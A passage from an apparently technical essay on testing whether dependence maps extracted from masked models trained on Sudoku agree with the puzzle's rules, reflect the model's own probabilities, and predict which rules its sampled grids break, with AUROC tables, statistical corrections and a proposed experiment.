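| Rules the model knows | AUROC, all peers | Precision, top 810 pairs | AUROC, pairs that share only a box |
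|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Rows and columns | 0.90 | 81% | 0.50 |
| Rows only | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Rows, columns and altered boxes | 0.93 | 80% | 0.77 |
| None | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |

The model with the wrong boxes has a higher AUROC than the model with no box rule. Its AUROC is 0.77 even on pairs that share only a box, because those pairs are indirectly dependent under its own rules. A model can therefore have an AUROC above 0.9 even when one of its rules is false.

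As with RNA, AUROC does not reflect how rare linked pairs are. A threshold that selects 80 percent of the linked pairs and 10 percent of the others has a precision of 73 percent in Sudoku, but only 17 percent in a protein with 4,000 pairs and 100 contacts.

A probe can also rank cases well but have a bad threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on the starting boards of Sudoku puzzles and applied them as the model filled in the cells. The share of completely correct answers fell towards zero, but the AUROC stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers. The information was still there, but the probes' thresholds were wrong because each row, column and box now contained far more digits.

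A score can have a perfect AUROC without measuring dependence. In one family of artificial tasks that Asadov and colleagues used, the tokens were independent only when the separate predictions left almost no uncertainty. Six simple measures of certainty therefore identified the independent sets perfectly, though none of them measures dependence.

A map should also beat a guess based on distance. Nearby cells in Sudoku are often peers, so a network that had learned only to link nearby cells could seem to have learned much of Sudoku's structure. Of the 828 pairs of cells whose centres are at most three cell widths apart, 540 are peers, so guessing that all of them are peers has a precision of 65 percent. For the 398 pairs at most two widths apart, the precision is 86 percent.

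Comparing pairs at the same distance removes this explanation. A grid has 128 pairs of diagonal neighbours, of which 72 lie within one box and are peers, and 56 cross a boundary between boxes. On an empty grid, the perfect model's dependence is 0.118 nats for the first group and at most 0.0138 for the second. If a model had learned only the effect of distance, its dependence would be the same for both groups.

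Dividing the 5 percent significance level by the number of pairs tested, 3,240, prevents nearly all false positives but misses weak dependence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/3,240, and reports the first k pairs. If 810 pairs pass, the cut-off is 0.0125 instead of 0.000015. Under standard assumptions, on average at most 5 percent of the reported pairs are independent. Scores computed by counting finished outputs first need a correction for sampling bias.

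One can test a whole map by shuffling the names of the 81 cells many times and recomputing the precision each time. If the 810 selected pairs were random, their precision would average 25 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A map with a precision of 30 percent would be clearly better than chance, even though 70 percent of its top pairs were wrong.

### Does the map predict what the model does?

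A map can be valid in three senses. It can agree with the rules of the world, accurately reflect the model's own probabilities, or predict which rules the outputs will break.

If Model B has learned its rules perfectly, two cells that share only an ordinary box will hold the same digit in one-sixth of its grids. A faithful map gives such pairs 0.0138 nats, instead of the 0.118 they would have in ordinary Sudoku, and so correctly predicts that B will break the ordinary box rule. A list of the 810 ordinary peer pairs would match Sudoku perfectly but wrongly predict that B follows that rule.

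Occasional clashes lower a peer's score, but very frequent ones raise it again, so a prediction of clashes should use the full table of joint probabilities.

An experiment could measure all three kinds of validity:

1. Train models A and B, and a third model on grids that follow only the row and column rules. Save copies during training, so that the copies break rules at different rates.
2. Choose boards with few or no clues, and compute each copy's brute-force map and joint tables. Train a predictor for each copy as well.
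3. For agreement, compare the brute-force maps with the exact Sudoku maps for the same boards, separately for rows, columns and boxes.
4. For faithfulness, compare each predictor's map with the brute-force map from the same copy, and check that it beats the average map.
5. For behaviour, generate 10,000 grids per board, one cell at a time and with unaltered probabilities. Count how often each pair of peers clashes, and test whether the joint tables predict this better than the entropies of the cells do.

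If the sampler fills the two cells of a pair first, the joint table for that order gives their clash rate exactly. Completed grids are a harder test, because the model usually fills many other cells between the two and can make mistakes that the table doesn't include.

The expected results for an empty grid, if A and B have learned their rules perfectly, are as follows:

| Model, map and sampler | Agrees with Sudoku | Faithful to the model | Predicts clashes |
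|---|---|---|---|
| A, brute-force map, one cell at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, brute-force map, one cell at a time | Not for boxes | Yes | Yes |
| B, list of ordinary peers, one cell at a time | Yes | No | No |
| A, brute-force map, all cells at once | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the model knows the rules, but the sampler draws every cell independently, so peers match one time in nine.

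Clashes measure behaviour better than Asadov and colleagues' decoding error, which is how often filling a block at once gives a different answer from filling it one position at a time. Decoding error had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.64 with their estimates of total correlation. It also requires the one-at-a-time answer as a reference, which counting clashes does not. When the later text was also hidden, that reference answer depended on the order in which the positions were filled, and eight orders typically gave two different answers.

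Disabling part of the network would test the link between map and behaviour more directly. Kniazev and Fijalkow found an attention head that lowers the logits of illegal digits in the central box. If a masked model has a similar head, disabling it should lower the map's scores for pairs in that box and cause more clashes there, with little change in the other boxes. If clashes increased but the scores stayed the same, the map would miss part of how the model follows the rule.
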